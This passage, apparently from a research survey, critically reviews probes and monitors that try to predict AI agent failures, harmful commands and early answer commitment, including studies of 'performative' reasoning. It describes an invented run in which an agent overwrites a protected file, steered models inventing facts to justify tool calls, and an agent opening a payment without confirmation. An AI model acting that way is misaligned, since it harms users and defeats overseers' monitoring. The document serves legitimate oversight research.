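
A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task never changed the decision, so the effect depends on the vector's direction as well as its size.

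The models often gave reasons for the choice they had been pushed into. When asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't. When pushed towards a tool call, it still identified the request as one to play music, but gave setting the volume to 100 as the correct action because that was the tool available. On When2Call, two language-model judges agreed on how to classify 58 of the cases in which the push had made this model call a tool. In 53 of those, the model had invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call.

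These results show that the direction influences the decision, but not that the model had already decided before it began reasoning. The researchers computed the vector from activations at that point but added it both while the model read the prompt and while it generated text. The intervention could therefore have worked by altering the reasoning as the model wrote it. Qwen3-4B's results fit this explanation. On When2Call, the same intervention induced a tool call in 62% of cases when the model reasoned, but in only 29% when it responded without reasoning.

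The timing is clearer in Wu and colleagues' experiment because they changed the activation only once, at the last token of the prompt. Across eight models, this switched the call to the target tool in 56–78% of 210 tool pairs, while random vectors of the same length switched at most three pairs. But they made the change at the last layer, where it did little more than raise the score of the first token of the tool's name. In the middle layers of three models, the vector switched more calls than a vector that only raised that score, which suggests that the choice is partly made before the last layer. The models in these tests wrote the tool's name immediately, so the results don't show whether a choice made at the prompt would persist through long reasoning.

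*Why2Speak* tested models with and without reasoning before they acted. The models followed a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent, a choice that the text alone predicted poorly. When Qwen3-8B reasoned first, a probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.664, barely above the text baseline's 0.631. A probe after the reasoning scored 0.976, but the reasoning may already have stated the decision by then. In a version of the model trained to decide without reasoning, the probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.997, against 0.621 for the text. Activations at the end of the prompt can therefore reveal the choice almost perfectly when the model has to act at once, but they can reveal little when it has yet to reason.

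## How many steps ahead can a failure be seen, and can its starting step be found?

A probe that fires a few tokens before a command leaves almost no time to react. To get a longer warning, researchers train probes on labels taken from later in the run. Lookahead probes learn to predict what will be true a fixed number of steps after their read point, and others learn to predict how the run will end. In the invented run, such a probe might warn at step 10 that the agent will overwrite `release.yaml`.

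After the incident, the owner would also want to know the step at which the run went wrong. A probe can predict failure well and still be unable to find that step.

### Fifty steps ahead in coding runs

Silva and colleagues looked furthest ahead. They collected 22,714 runs from two coding models, which attempted each task up to ten times. For every distance $k$ from 0 to 50 steps, they trained a separate logistic regression probe to predict from an activation at one step whether the code would pass its tests $k$ steps later. They left out the last 50 steps of each run so that every probe used the same tokens. The table shows approximate AUROCs for the model Laguna-XS.2 on two benchmarks of real software issues.

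| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Plateau, up to 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues conclude that the agents represent programs they have not yet written, up to roughly 25 steps in advance. But the probe could be detecting only whether the present code works. Each test result remained the label until the next edit. Half of all runs had two edits or fewer, while the median run had 52 steps, so the code five steps later is often the same code. A probe that detects only whether the present code works would therefore predict the later label even if the agent anticipated nothing. Its AUROC would also fall as $k$ grows, because more edits come in between. A fairer test of anticipation would use only the cases in which an edit changes the label between the two steps.

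The plateau, though, suggests that the probes detect something that stays the same throughout a run, and task difficulty is an obvious candidate. If the probes were reading a plan, their scores should keep falling towards 0.5 as the distance grows. No task appears in both the training and test sets, so the probes can't have memorised which tasks are hard, but they could have learned general signs of difficulty, such as the programming language or the kind of bug. Silva and colleagues cite work in which a probe on the question alone predicted whether a model would answer correctly.

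Very little information about difficulty would be enough. Suppose half of the tasks look easier from the prompt and half look harder, and that 50 steps later the code passes its tests in 60% of the easier cases and 40% of the harder ones. A predictor that knows only which group a task belongs to ranks a passing case above a failing one with probability

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6) = 0.60$$

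The second term counts ties as half. The result equals the plateau on SWE-Bench Pro, and a 52% to 48% split would give the 0.52 on SWE-bench Verified.

The study's only control, shuffled labels, can't rule this out. A probe or text classifier given only the initial prompt would show how much of the plateau was predictable before the agent did anything. Measuring the AUROC within tasks would also help, because if it fell to 0.5, the plateau would not be evidence about plans. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' failure probes on the same model were close to chance within tasks, which gives some reason to expect such a fall.

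The plateau also comes from an unusual part of the data. The harness stopped every run at 100 steps, so removing the last 50 left at most the first 50 steps of any run and excluded runs shorter than 50 steps. Just over half of the runs reached 50 steps. A second analysis looked at most 15 steps ahead, which kept 90–99% of the runs, and found the same decline. The selection therefore doesn't explain the decline over short distances, but the second analysis didn't look far enough ahead to test the plateau.

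### Failures three steps away and harmful commands one step away

*Goal-Drift Probes* reports a much higher figure for predictions made fewer steps ahead. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, working in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cleaning a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Linear probes predicted failure three steps in advance with an AUROC of 0.989.

An ALFWorld run normally ends when the agent succeeds or runs out of steps. Failed runs therefore tend to be long, and a high step number alone suggests failure. To control for this, the study removed from the activations everything that a linear function of the step number could predict. The AUROC stayed at 0.939 or above in every layer. This control helps, but it removes only linear effects, so a direction in the activations that becomes active only near the step limit would partly survive. Comparing successful and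 failed runs at the same step would avoid the problem.

In the study's tests on new data, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on types of task they hadn't seen, and the method reached 0.97–0.98 on a second model. The AUROC was lower on two fresh collections of runs with new random seeds (0.88–0.91) and on a separate set of about 970 ALFWorld runs (0.88–0.90). These lower figures are the better guide to how the probe would do on a new incident, and the drop suggests that part of the 0.989 came from peculiarities of the original collection.

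Different kinds of failure produced similar probe directions, with cosines of at least 0.79 between them (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). The study interprets this as a single "about-to-fail" axis. A supervisor could use such a probe to decide when to stop the agent, but the owner of `release.yaml` couldn't learn from it whether the problem was a missed notice, a misread error message or a loop of useless commands.

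Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent MechSuits*, tried to predict harmful acts instead of failed tasks. They gave command-line agents both ordinary requests and requests to carry out attacks, and labelled the steps that did harm. They trained a linear probe to recognise harmful steps, then applied it, without retraining, to the step before each one. It flagged 12 of 13 of these earlier steps for Llama 3.1 8B and 30 of 31 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

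Luo and colleagues report these results as accuracies of 92.3% and 96.8%, but every example in the test came just before a harmful step, so a probe that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The figures are detection rates, with no accompanying false-alarm rate. The probe's lead over models that read the text is also small, since the best language-model judge caught 11 of the 13 harmful steps in one set and 27 of the 31 in the other. Over five repetitions of the experiment, the probe's average detection rate was 96.9% for Llama and 89.7% for Qwen.

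The training data are another reason for doubt. Luo and colleagues kept only the harmful steps and the refusals from the attack tasks, so the probe was never trained on those tasks' preparatory steps as examples of harmless behaviour. It could have learned to fire whenever the user's request was malicious and the agent hadn't refused. If so, it would fire as readily five steps before the harm as one step before.

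Luo and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They say they found few examples because the small models they used plan badly and often attempt the whole attack in their first command, leaving no harmless step before it. A more capable agent that prepares its acts over many steps would provide more examples and a harder test.

### Coming moves in a grid world

A probe can be trained to predict an agent's next several actions rather than an outcome. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this with GPT-OSS-20B, which had to reach a goal in a grid of open squares and walls. The prompt showed the whole grid, with one token per square, and the agent chose one move at a time. They trained probes to recover the agent's position, the goal's location and the agent's upcoming moves from activations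 before and after the model's reasoning.

Activations from before the reasoning held more information about the grid's layout and longer sequences of moves, while those from after it were more focused on the next move. If coding agents behave similarly, a probe that reads activations only at the token that opens a tool call, as Sarfati's does, could miss a plan that reading them earlier would reveal.

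An agent's future moves can often be worked out from the grid, so decoding them doesn't by itself prove that the agent has a plan. The agent usually took a shortest path when the grid was small and open, so a probe that had learned to find shortest paths would predict its moves well. A grid with two routes of equal length would help distinguish a plan from what the probe can work out itself. Arghal and colleagues built such grids for a behavioural test, with a useless key on one of the routes, and the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. If a probe predicted the route before the agent's first move with accuracy clearly above 67.3%, it would be detecting something the grid doesn't determine.

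### Why a good forecast need not change at the decisive step

Many forecasting probes learn from broadcast labels, which mark every step of a run with the run's final outcome. The training objective determines what such a probe estimates. Let $Y$ be 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 otherwise, and let $h_{1:t}$ be the activations up to step $t$.

Take all the training examples with the same activations $h$, and suppose a fraction $q$ of them come from runs that failed. If the probe gives these examples the score $g$, its average loss on them is

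$$-q \ln g - (1-q)\ln(1-g)$$

The derivative with respect to $g$ is

$$-\frac{q}{g} + \frac{1-q}{1-g}$$

which is zero only at $g = q$. The score that minimises the loss is therefore the proportion of failures among runs that look like this one so far:

$$g^*(h_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y \mid h_{1:t}\,\right]$$

Subhnil and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. The proof applies to an ideal probe with unlimited data and no restriction on its form, which a real linear probe only approximates. This ideal probe's output equals the true chance of failure given the text only if the activations it reads preserve all the information in the text about the outcome.

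This objective does not depend on when the failure began. If agents given the invented task overwrite the protected file in 80% of runs, the ideal score is already 0.8 at step 1, and a rule that dates the failure to the first time the score crosses a threshold would place it before the agent had done anything.

The score also has no reason to jump at the step that does the damage. Write $p_t$ for the ideal score at step $t$. Because it already averages over everything that might happen next,

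$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,p_{t+1} \mid h_{1:t}\,\right] = p_t$$

The score changes only when something happens that makes failure more or less likely than it already seemed. If agents overwrite the file in 90% of runs of one task and 10% of runs of another, the same act at step 18 can raise the score by 0.1 in the first task and by 0.9 in the second. An expected mistake therefore barely changes the score, and a rule that dates the onset to the largest jump may pick an earlier, more surprising step instead.

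Harmless steps can also make the forecast jump. Suppose careless runs often begin with the agent opening every configuration file at once. When the agent does this at step 4, the forecast rises because the habit is common in runs that fail, even though opening the files damaged nothing and the agent could still have continued more carefully.

### Training the score to rise

In *TRACES*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that estimates at every step whether an agent's run will end up unsafe. They had labels only for whole runs. For comparison, they trained one version on plain broadcast labels, which give every step the label of its run. The table shows that version's results on ATBench, a benchmark of tool-using runs, about half of which are unsafe.

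| Measure (%) | Broadcast labels | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs with an alarm before the end | 86.9 | 41.4 |
| Precision of early alarms | 56.6 | 75.9 |
| Separation of safe from unsafe runs while unfinished | 74.2 | 77.9 |

With broadcast labels, the monitor told unfinished safe and unsafe runs apart almost as well, but it raised alarms so often that little more than half of its early alarms were correct. Flagging runs at random would be correct about half the time.

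The full method gives the early steps of unsafe runs little weight as positive examples and more weight to later ones. It also adds a penalty whenever an earlier step of an unsafe run doesn't score sufficiently below a later one:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max(0,\; m - \ell_{\text{late}} + \ell_{\text{early}})$$

Here $\ell$ is the monitor's score before conversion to a probability and $m$ is the required gap. This penalty makes the monitor's alarms more useful, but it also makes its curves harder to interpret, since the score tends to climb during unsafe runs partly because training rewarded increases.

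In one example, an agent enriched a list of business contacts, stored personal details, used account access tokens and finally opened a payment session without asking for confirmation. The score rose sharply at step 6 of 10, before the payment step. Li and colleagues present this as early detection of a growing risk. They may be right, but the run has no labelled onset to check step 6 against, and the training would favour a mid-run rise even if no single step had been decisive.

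TRACES can't date the agent's own knowledge in any case, because it reads the activations of an observer model and not the agent's.

### Scoring steps by rerunning the agent

A more direct way to label a step is to restart the agent from that point many times and count how often it succeeds. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) did this for Llama-2-7B agents in ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. They used the average reward over the restarts as the step's score, $r_t$.

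They turned the scores into labels with conformal prediction, a method that compares a new case with a reference set. For each step they computed two numbers, roughly the share of known successful steps that scored as low or lower and the share of known failing steps that scored as high or higher. They labelled a step as failing if the first share was under 10% and the second was not, and as successful in the reverse case. Under the method's assumptions, this limits each kind of labelling error to 10%. Steps that fit both groups or neither received no label, so the probes were used only on the clearer cases.

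Kaur and colleagues then trained a separate linear probe for each step number and layer, so no probe could use the step number to improve its accuracy. In ScienceWorld, accuracy was 83–100% on familiar tasks and 50–100% on new ones. In ALFWorld, it ranged from 60% to 95%.

The ALFWorld probes were most accurate at the start. Probes on all four reported layers reached 95% accuracy at step 2, but only 60–75% at step 4. At step 1 the agent only acknowledges its instructions, so by step 2 it has had almost no chance to make a mistake, and restarting it from there measures its chance of success on nearly the whole task. Task difficulty is therefore the simplest explanation for the probes' accuracy at step 2, and it could also explain the plateau in the coding runs.

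The test sets also appear to have been small. Every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, which would fit a test set of 20 cases, where each case changes the result by five points. Each step also has its own probe, so the outputs don't form a single series in which a rise or fall could show when a failure began.

### The step at which recovery is lost

Subhnil and colleagues used restarts to define the decisive step, then tested whether probes could find it. They studied mathematics rather than agent runs. The reasoning models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each produced 144,000 solutions to hard problems, and the researchers divided each solution into steps of at least 400 tokens. For every solution with a wrong answer, they restarted the model from the beginning, from each of the first two steps and from every second step after that. They generated 8 or sometimes 16 continuations from each point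 and recorded the share that reached the right answer.

Let $V_t$ be the chance of a right answer when the model continues from step $t$. Subhnil and colleagues look at the best chance available from that step to the end of the solution as it was actually written, and take the first step at which this falls to 10% or less:

$$V^*_t = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}, \qquad t_{\text{lost}} = \min\{t : V^*_t \le 0.1\}$$

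The maximum over later steps prevents a temporary dip from counting. Applied to the protected file, $V_t$ would be the chance that the agent leaves `release.yaml` alone. Suppose an investigator restarts the agent 20 times from several points in the run, with these results:

| Restarted after step | 9 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File left alone, out of 20 | 15 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

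The rate after step 12 is only 10%, but it recovers to 45% after step 15. It falls again after step 16, when the agent has written its patching script, and does not recover. Step 16 is therefore the decisive step, two steps before the overwrite and seven steps after the probe decoded the protection.

The definition divides wrong solutions into three groups. In a "capability gap", the model has almost no chance of reaching the right answer even at the start. In a "near miss", it could still have reached the right answer from the last point tested. In the rest, here called mid-run failures, the model loses its chance during the run. The table shows the size of each group and how often a forecasting probe missed the failures in it.

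| Kind of failure | Share of wrong solutions, 4B | Share, 8B | Missed by the probe, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Mid-run failure | 39% | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 5% | 9% | 49% | 47% |

The forecasting probe was a small transformer rather than a linear classifier, and it was trained on broadcast labels. It predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven text features, such as the frequency of self-checks and the position of the final answer, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The probe's lead was statistically clear but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for concluding that it used information in the activations.

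The high miss rates are compatible with an AUROC of 0.81. A failure counts as missed if the probe gives the finished solution at least a 50% chance of being right. Only about 17% of the 8B model's solutions were wrong, so the probe can rate a wrong one well below average and still give it more than 50%. The cutoff can't explain why miss rates differ between kinds of failure. After controlling for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the chance of success at the start, mid-run failures were still 12.5 points more likely to be missed than near misses at 8B, and 3.7 points at 4B.

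This pattern depends on the probe as well as the model. A second probe read the same activations but learned from the restart results of the wrong solutions. The forecasting probe gave an 8B mid-run failure a higher final score than a near miss in 76% of comparisons, while the second probe did so in 40%. Their training also differed in other ways, so the labels may not fully explain the gap.

### Probes against a rule that knows only the length

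If a broadcast-label probe detected the loss of recovery, its predicted chance of a right answer should drop at the decisive step. In the 8B model's solutions, the prediction was on average 0.035 lower at that step than at other steps of the same solution, mostly because decisive steps tend to come late. Compared with other steps at a similar point in the solution, it was only 0.005 lower, and for the 4B model there was no detectable difference.

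Finding the exact step is even harder. Always guessing a point the same fraction of the way through the solution is a strong baseline, because half of the decisive steps came more than 70% of the way through the 4B model's solutions and more than 75% of the way through the 8B model's. The table shows how often each method came within two steps of the decisive one.

| Probe | Learned from | Probe's hits | Length rule's hits |
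|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer, 4B | labelled decisive steps | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Value, 4B | success rates of restarts | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Final-label, 4B | broadcast labels | 30.4% | 48.1% |
| Value, 8B | success rates of restarts | 42.9% | 50.3% |

The final-label probe picked the step where its predicted chance of success fell most. This is the largest-jump rule applied to a forecast, and it did worst. The same rule had done much better on Park and colleagues' robots, but they had trained their network to produce a jump, and dropping an object may be a more abrupt failure than a mathematical argument going wrong.

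Even the pointer probe did slightly worse than the length rule, although it had access to the finished solution and was trained on the decisive steps. Averaging five pointer probes gave a gain of 2.6 points over the length rule under one training scheme (95% interval 0.2 to 5.0). Under another scheme, the gain was 1.7 points and could have been chance. So the activations may contain a little information about the decisive step beyond length.

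The researchers suspect that noisy labels hide some of the signal. With 8 restarts, a step with a real success rate of 20% will show no successes about one time in six, if the restarts are independent. A second, smaller set of restarts on some of the same solutions gave 815 mid-run failures, 84 of which the first set had placed in a different group. A technical fault also meant that the stored activations came from slightly too early in the text, and in about half of the solutions the reading for the last step fell in an earlier one. Correcting this might improve the probes, so the results are evidence only against these particular probes.

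### What no live probe could find

Better training can't remove one limit on a monitor that judges a run as it happens. Two solutions might be identical up to step 12, where the outlook is poor. In one, the model later returns to a sound method and its chance of success recovers, while in the other it never does. By the definition above, recovery may already be lost at step 12 in the second solution but not in the first. Yet the activations up to step 12 are the same in both, so any probe that reads only those must give the same answer for both and be wrong about one of them.

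Subhnil and colleagues state this as a theorem. A function of the prefix can return $V^*_t$ exactly if and only if the prefix already fixes its value:

$$\operatorname{Var}(V^*_t \mid \text{prefix}) = 0$$

The probe can still estimate the average of $V^*_t$ over possible futures. The researchers didn't measure the variance across these futures, so we don't know how often the futures diverge enough to matter. They also don't use the theorem to explain their probes' poor results.

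The limit doesn't apply once the run is complete. The exact values of $V_t$ then identify the decisive step, which is the one after the last step from which recovery was still possible. Estimating those values requires restarting the run, but not from every step. A simulated search of the stored 4B results checked an average of 6.6 points per solution and located the decisive step to within two steps in 80.4% of cases. The search used the same restarts that had defined the correct answers, so fresh restarts would probably agree less well.

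Restarting a coding agent takes more work than restarting a mathematical solution, because the investigator has to restore the repository and any outside services to their state at each step and run the tools again. Tool results also add information that no earlier activation could have contained. If a test at step 11 fails because of a network fault and the agent responds by editing configuration files, the chance of success can change abruptly at a step where the agent made no mistake. Such jumps might make decisive steps easier to find than in mathematics, but the environment would have caused them.

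## Does a model settle on an answer before its written reasoning says so?

Multiple-choice questions avoid the complications of tools and repositories. The outcome is one of a few letters, and no new information enters after the question, so a researcher can stop the reasoning at any point and try to predict the model's final answer. If a probe can read that answer long before the reasoning reaches a conclusion, the model may have settled on it early and kept writing anyway. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggested that this happens with tool choices. For the owner of `release.yaml`, this would mean the agent's notes are a poor guide to when it settled on the overwrite.

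### Three readings of unfinished reasoning

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall across 57 subjects, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The researchers cut the reasoning off at successive points and used three methods to predict the model's eventual answer, right or wrong:

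- **Pooled probe:** An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token's activation, combines the whole prefix and outputs a probability for each of the four letters.
- **Forced answer:** Inserted text closes the reasoning and opens the answer, so that the model has to name a letter next.
- **Text monitor:** Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the question and the reasoning so far. Its instructions tell it not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the reasoning doesn't yet favour an answer.

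On the easy questions, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On the hard ones, all three started near chance and improved at similar rates. For an easy question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave answer B a probability above 90% from the first step, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this "performative" reasoning.

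To measure the gap, they fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the reasoning and averaged the difference between the slopes:

$$\left|\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}}\right|$$

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easy | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, easy | 0.435 | 0.334 |
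| GPT-OSS, hard | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The gap compares how fast the probe and the monitor improve. A probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would have a gap of zero, so the gap of 0.012 doesn't rule out a lead for the probe on hard questions.

The gap on easy questions could also be large because the monitor is not allowed to solve the question, so it has no evidence about the answer until the reasoning favours one. A second model that answered the question would probably predict many of DeepSeek-R1's answers without seeing any activations, since different models tend to get the same easy questions right. The probes predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers better than chance while it was still reading the question. The experiment therefore shows that the answer becomes apparent late in the written reasoning, but not that the activations contain more information about the answer than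 the question does.

A confident probe reading can also change later. On a question about Python, the probe's confidence in B rose to 90%. At step 38 the model noticed that the question specified Python 3, and both the reasoning and the probe switched to another answer. Dating the decision to the first time the probe reached 90% would have picked out an answer the model later abandoned. Of 522 easy runs, 215 started at 90% or above and stayed there. In those runs DeepSeek-R1 backtracked or reconsidered less than half as often per step as in the others, so at least some of its expressions of doubt reflected real uncertainty.

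### Why single-token probes missed the answer

Boppana and colleagues tested a linear probe that read one token at a time. Its accuracy averaged 31.9% across DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on easy questions, compared with 88.0% for the attention probe and 28.2% for the same attention probe trained on random labels. An investigator with only the linear probe would have concluded that the model settles on an answer at the very end, if at all. The comparison is a little unfair because the linear probe used training settings chosen for the attention probe, but that is unlikely to explain the 56-point gap.

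The linear probe had to work at every position in a long text, but the answer may be readable only at some of them. Single-token probes can do well when the position is fixed. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) probed five smaller models on yes-or-no questions, always at the last token before the reasoning. Their probes predicted the final answer with an AUROC of at least 0.988 on two tasks, spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, and 0.69–0.88 on logical deduction. Reasoning generally helped most on logical deduction, where it raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65% to 90%.

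The answer appears even later when the model must work through a problem one item at a time. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, asked a model whether a digit occurred an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Their probe's accuracy stayed at about 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%.

Cox and colleagues also tested whether the early answer was settled, and found that contrary reasoning could still overturn it. They took questions that the models had answered correctly and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. At most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly didn't need the reasoning. But when the researchers supplied reasoning that contained a misleading mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, the task on which the probes had been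 almost perfect.

### The point where the answer stops changing

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answers to find the point of commitment. They cut the reasoning of three open models after every sentence, closed it, added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" and recorded the model's reply. Let $p_i$ be the model's confidence in whichever answer it prefers after sentence $i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises this confidence most:

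$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

The largest-jump rule places the boundary at the largest rise. That rise stands out in 3,119 runs of gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, where it was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came 13–23% of the way through the reasoning in many of Gemma 4's runs and 43–68% of the way through in gpt-oss-20b's.

Scalena and colleagues conclude that when a model settles on its answer depends more on the model than on the difficulty of the task, whereas Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty mattered a great deal. The difference could be due to sampling. Scalena and colleagues discarded every run in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which removes the kind of question on which Boppana and colleagues found the largest gaps.

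Next they corrupted the reasoning by changing some of its numbers by up to 5. In one condition, they kept the whole text and changed only numbers after the boundary. In the other, they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed numbers in that part. The table shows how many of gpt-oss-20b's answers to competition problems stayed the same.

| Share of numbers changed | Changes after the boundary | Changes before the boundary |
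|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 61% |
| 50% | 72% | 27% |

They infer that the reasoning after the boundary has little or no effect on the answer, but the figures support a weaker claim. A run with a corrupted ending still contained all the sound reasoning that had produced the answer, while a run with a corrupted beginning had no sound copy of it. When half of the later numbers were wrong, 28% of the answers changed, so the model was still using what it wrote after it had apparently settled.

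An attention probe trained to recognise the boundary tended to place it too late. On new problems of the kind it was trained on, it fired too early in 2–16% of runs, depending on the model, and exactly at the boundary in 4–27%. The median delay was 9–30% of the reasoning. Scalena and colleagues tested no agents. A coding agent makes a new choice at every call, and they warn that a run with tools may have no single final answer, and so no such boundary.

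### A decision that appeared only at the end

*Why2Speak* studies whether a model speaks in a group conversation or stays silent, which is closer to an agent's choice of whether to overwrite a file. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted Qwen3-8B's choice barely better than the text alone did, but after the reasoning it predicted the choice almost perfectly. Probes at 25%, 50% and 75% of the reasoning still had AUROCs of only 0.64–0.68, against 0.631 for the text alone, so most of the improvement came after the 75% point.

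The experiment had only 196 cases and no measurements between 75% and the end, so it can't show where in the last quarter the decision formed. A modest early signal also appeared with complete conversations rather than three-line extracts. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with a model that decides first and then writes a justification.

Probes could read other information from the start. Each conversation contained one of five kinds of gap, such as a factual error or an undefined concept. Before the reasoning began, a probe identified the kind of gap with a balanced accuracy of 51%, compared with about 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the reasoning, its accuracy had fallen to 34%. The kind of gap is a property of the text, so the early result shows that the model had understood the text, not that it had chosen an answer. Similarly, an agent could register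 at step 9 that `release.yaml` is protected, several steps before it decides anything about the file.

### Interrupting a model can change its answer

Forced answers also have a weakness, because the model might never have stopped at that point. In *Why2Speak*, cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of the decisions, but replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Nearly all of the changes were from silence to speech, and Qwen3-8B speaks almost every time when it has no reasoning. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the reasoning, regardless of its content.

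Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found a larger effect on addition problems. The table shows how often two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct gave the right answer to 100 sums with different amounts of written reasoning in their context.

| Reasoning supplied | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 98–99% |
| First two-thirds | 17–22% |
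| All of it | 89–96% |

The models could probably still do the sum. Dalton suggests that an unfinished calculation makes them more likely to give a partial result, such as the digit for one column. Boppana and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect in two smaller models related to DeepSeek-R1, whose forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning.

Dalton therefore uses a strict definition of commitment. Let $A_j$ be 1 if the forced answer at point $j$ is correct and 0 otherwise. Commitment begins at the first point from which every later forced answer is correct:

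$$k^* = \min\{k : A_j = 1 \text{ for every } j \ge k\}$$

On sums with four or six digits, at most 19% of runs had reached this point halfway through the reasoning, and at most 44% had reached it 80% of the way through. The definition counts only correct answers, so a run that settled firmly on a wrong sum would not count as having reached it.

Dalton concludes that an answer a probe can decode early may not be the one the model would give if asked at that moment. The addition experiments support this only indirectly. Probes there could detect whether a column had a carry, with an average accuracy of 71–74% at the end of the prompt against a baseline of 55–57%, but probes for the digits of the result never did better than guessing the most common digit. So Dalton shows that a model's ability to answer can come and go, but didn't observe a probe decoding the right sum while the model gave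 a different one.

This also casts some doubt on the single sharp boundary that Scalena and colleagues report. They discarded runs in which the model was right without reasoning, which would have removed any run where the model started with the right answer, abandoned it and later returned to it.

### The name about to be written

A probe trained to predict the model's final answer may only be detecting a name the model is about to write, because the activation just before a name must contain the information needed to write it. To separate these two possibilities, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* trains two probes at the same token, one to predict the next candidate the model will name and the other to predict its final answer.

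The main task, DecisionDepth, is a synthetic puzzle in which the candidates play symmetrical roles, so no surface feature marks the right one. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the puzzles. The final-answer probe could decode the answer mainly when the model was about to write it. The probe's accuracy was 18.2%, which is chance, sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion. It rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens afterwards.

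In the conclusion, the next name and the final answer are the same, so the main test uses a point where they differ, the token just before the model first names a wrong candidate. It includes only correct runs in which the right candidate hasn't yet appeared. At that token, the probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time, and the probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time.

The two probes face different odds. With $K$ candidates, a guess at the final answer is right with probability $1/K$. The next name is always a wrong candidate, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right one would succeed with probability $1/(K-1)$. The study subtracts the matching baseline from each accuracy, averaged over puzzles, and calls the difference the emission gap:

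$$\Delta_{\text{emit}} = \left[\text{Acc}(\text{next}) - \mathbb{E}\tfrac{1}{K-1}\right] - \left[\text{Acc}(\text{final}) - \mathbb{E}\tfrac{1}{K}\right]$$

The gap is $(0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186) \approx 0.70$ for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.575 for Llama 3.1 8B. A positive gap means that the next name is easier to read than the final answer. The pattern held from layer 20 of 32 onwards, not only at the last layer, where the model must be ready to produce a word. At layer 16 the probes could read neither target.

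A probe trained near the conclusion may have learned to predict the next name the model will write. If so, applying it earlier in the reasoning would label each candidate in turn as the model's decision.

A score near chance might mean only that the final-answer probe was too insensitive. To check this, the researchers planted a signal by adding the vector that represents the right candidate to every activation. They did this at three strengths and retrained the probe each time. The table shows the probe's accuracy on the final answer.

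| Model | Nothing added | About 1/30 strength | 1/10 strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.221 | 0.249 | 0.317 | 0.975 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.240 | 0.217 | 0.289 | 0.867 |

In Qwen3.5-4B, even the weakest planted signal raised the probe's accuracy above its natural level. If the activations carry the final answer in this form, its strength is therefore less than about a thirtieth of the full planted signal. For Llama, the limit is between a thirtieth and a tenth. Either model could still encode its answer in another form that the probe would miss.

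In another experiment, just before the model named one candidate, the researchers replaced its layer-20 activation with one taken from just before it named another. The model then wrote the other name in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they replaced nothing. This suggests that the name the model is about to write is separable from its final answer. The experiment was exploratory, though, and the researchers draw no causal conclusion from it because the intervention they had planned in advance failed its own check.

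### A setting where the order reverses

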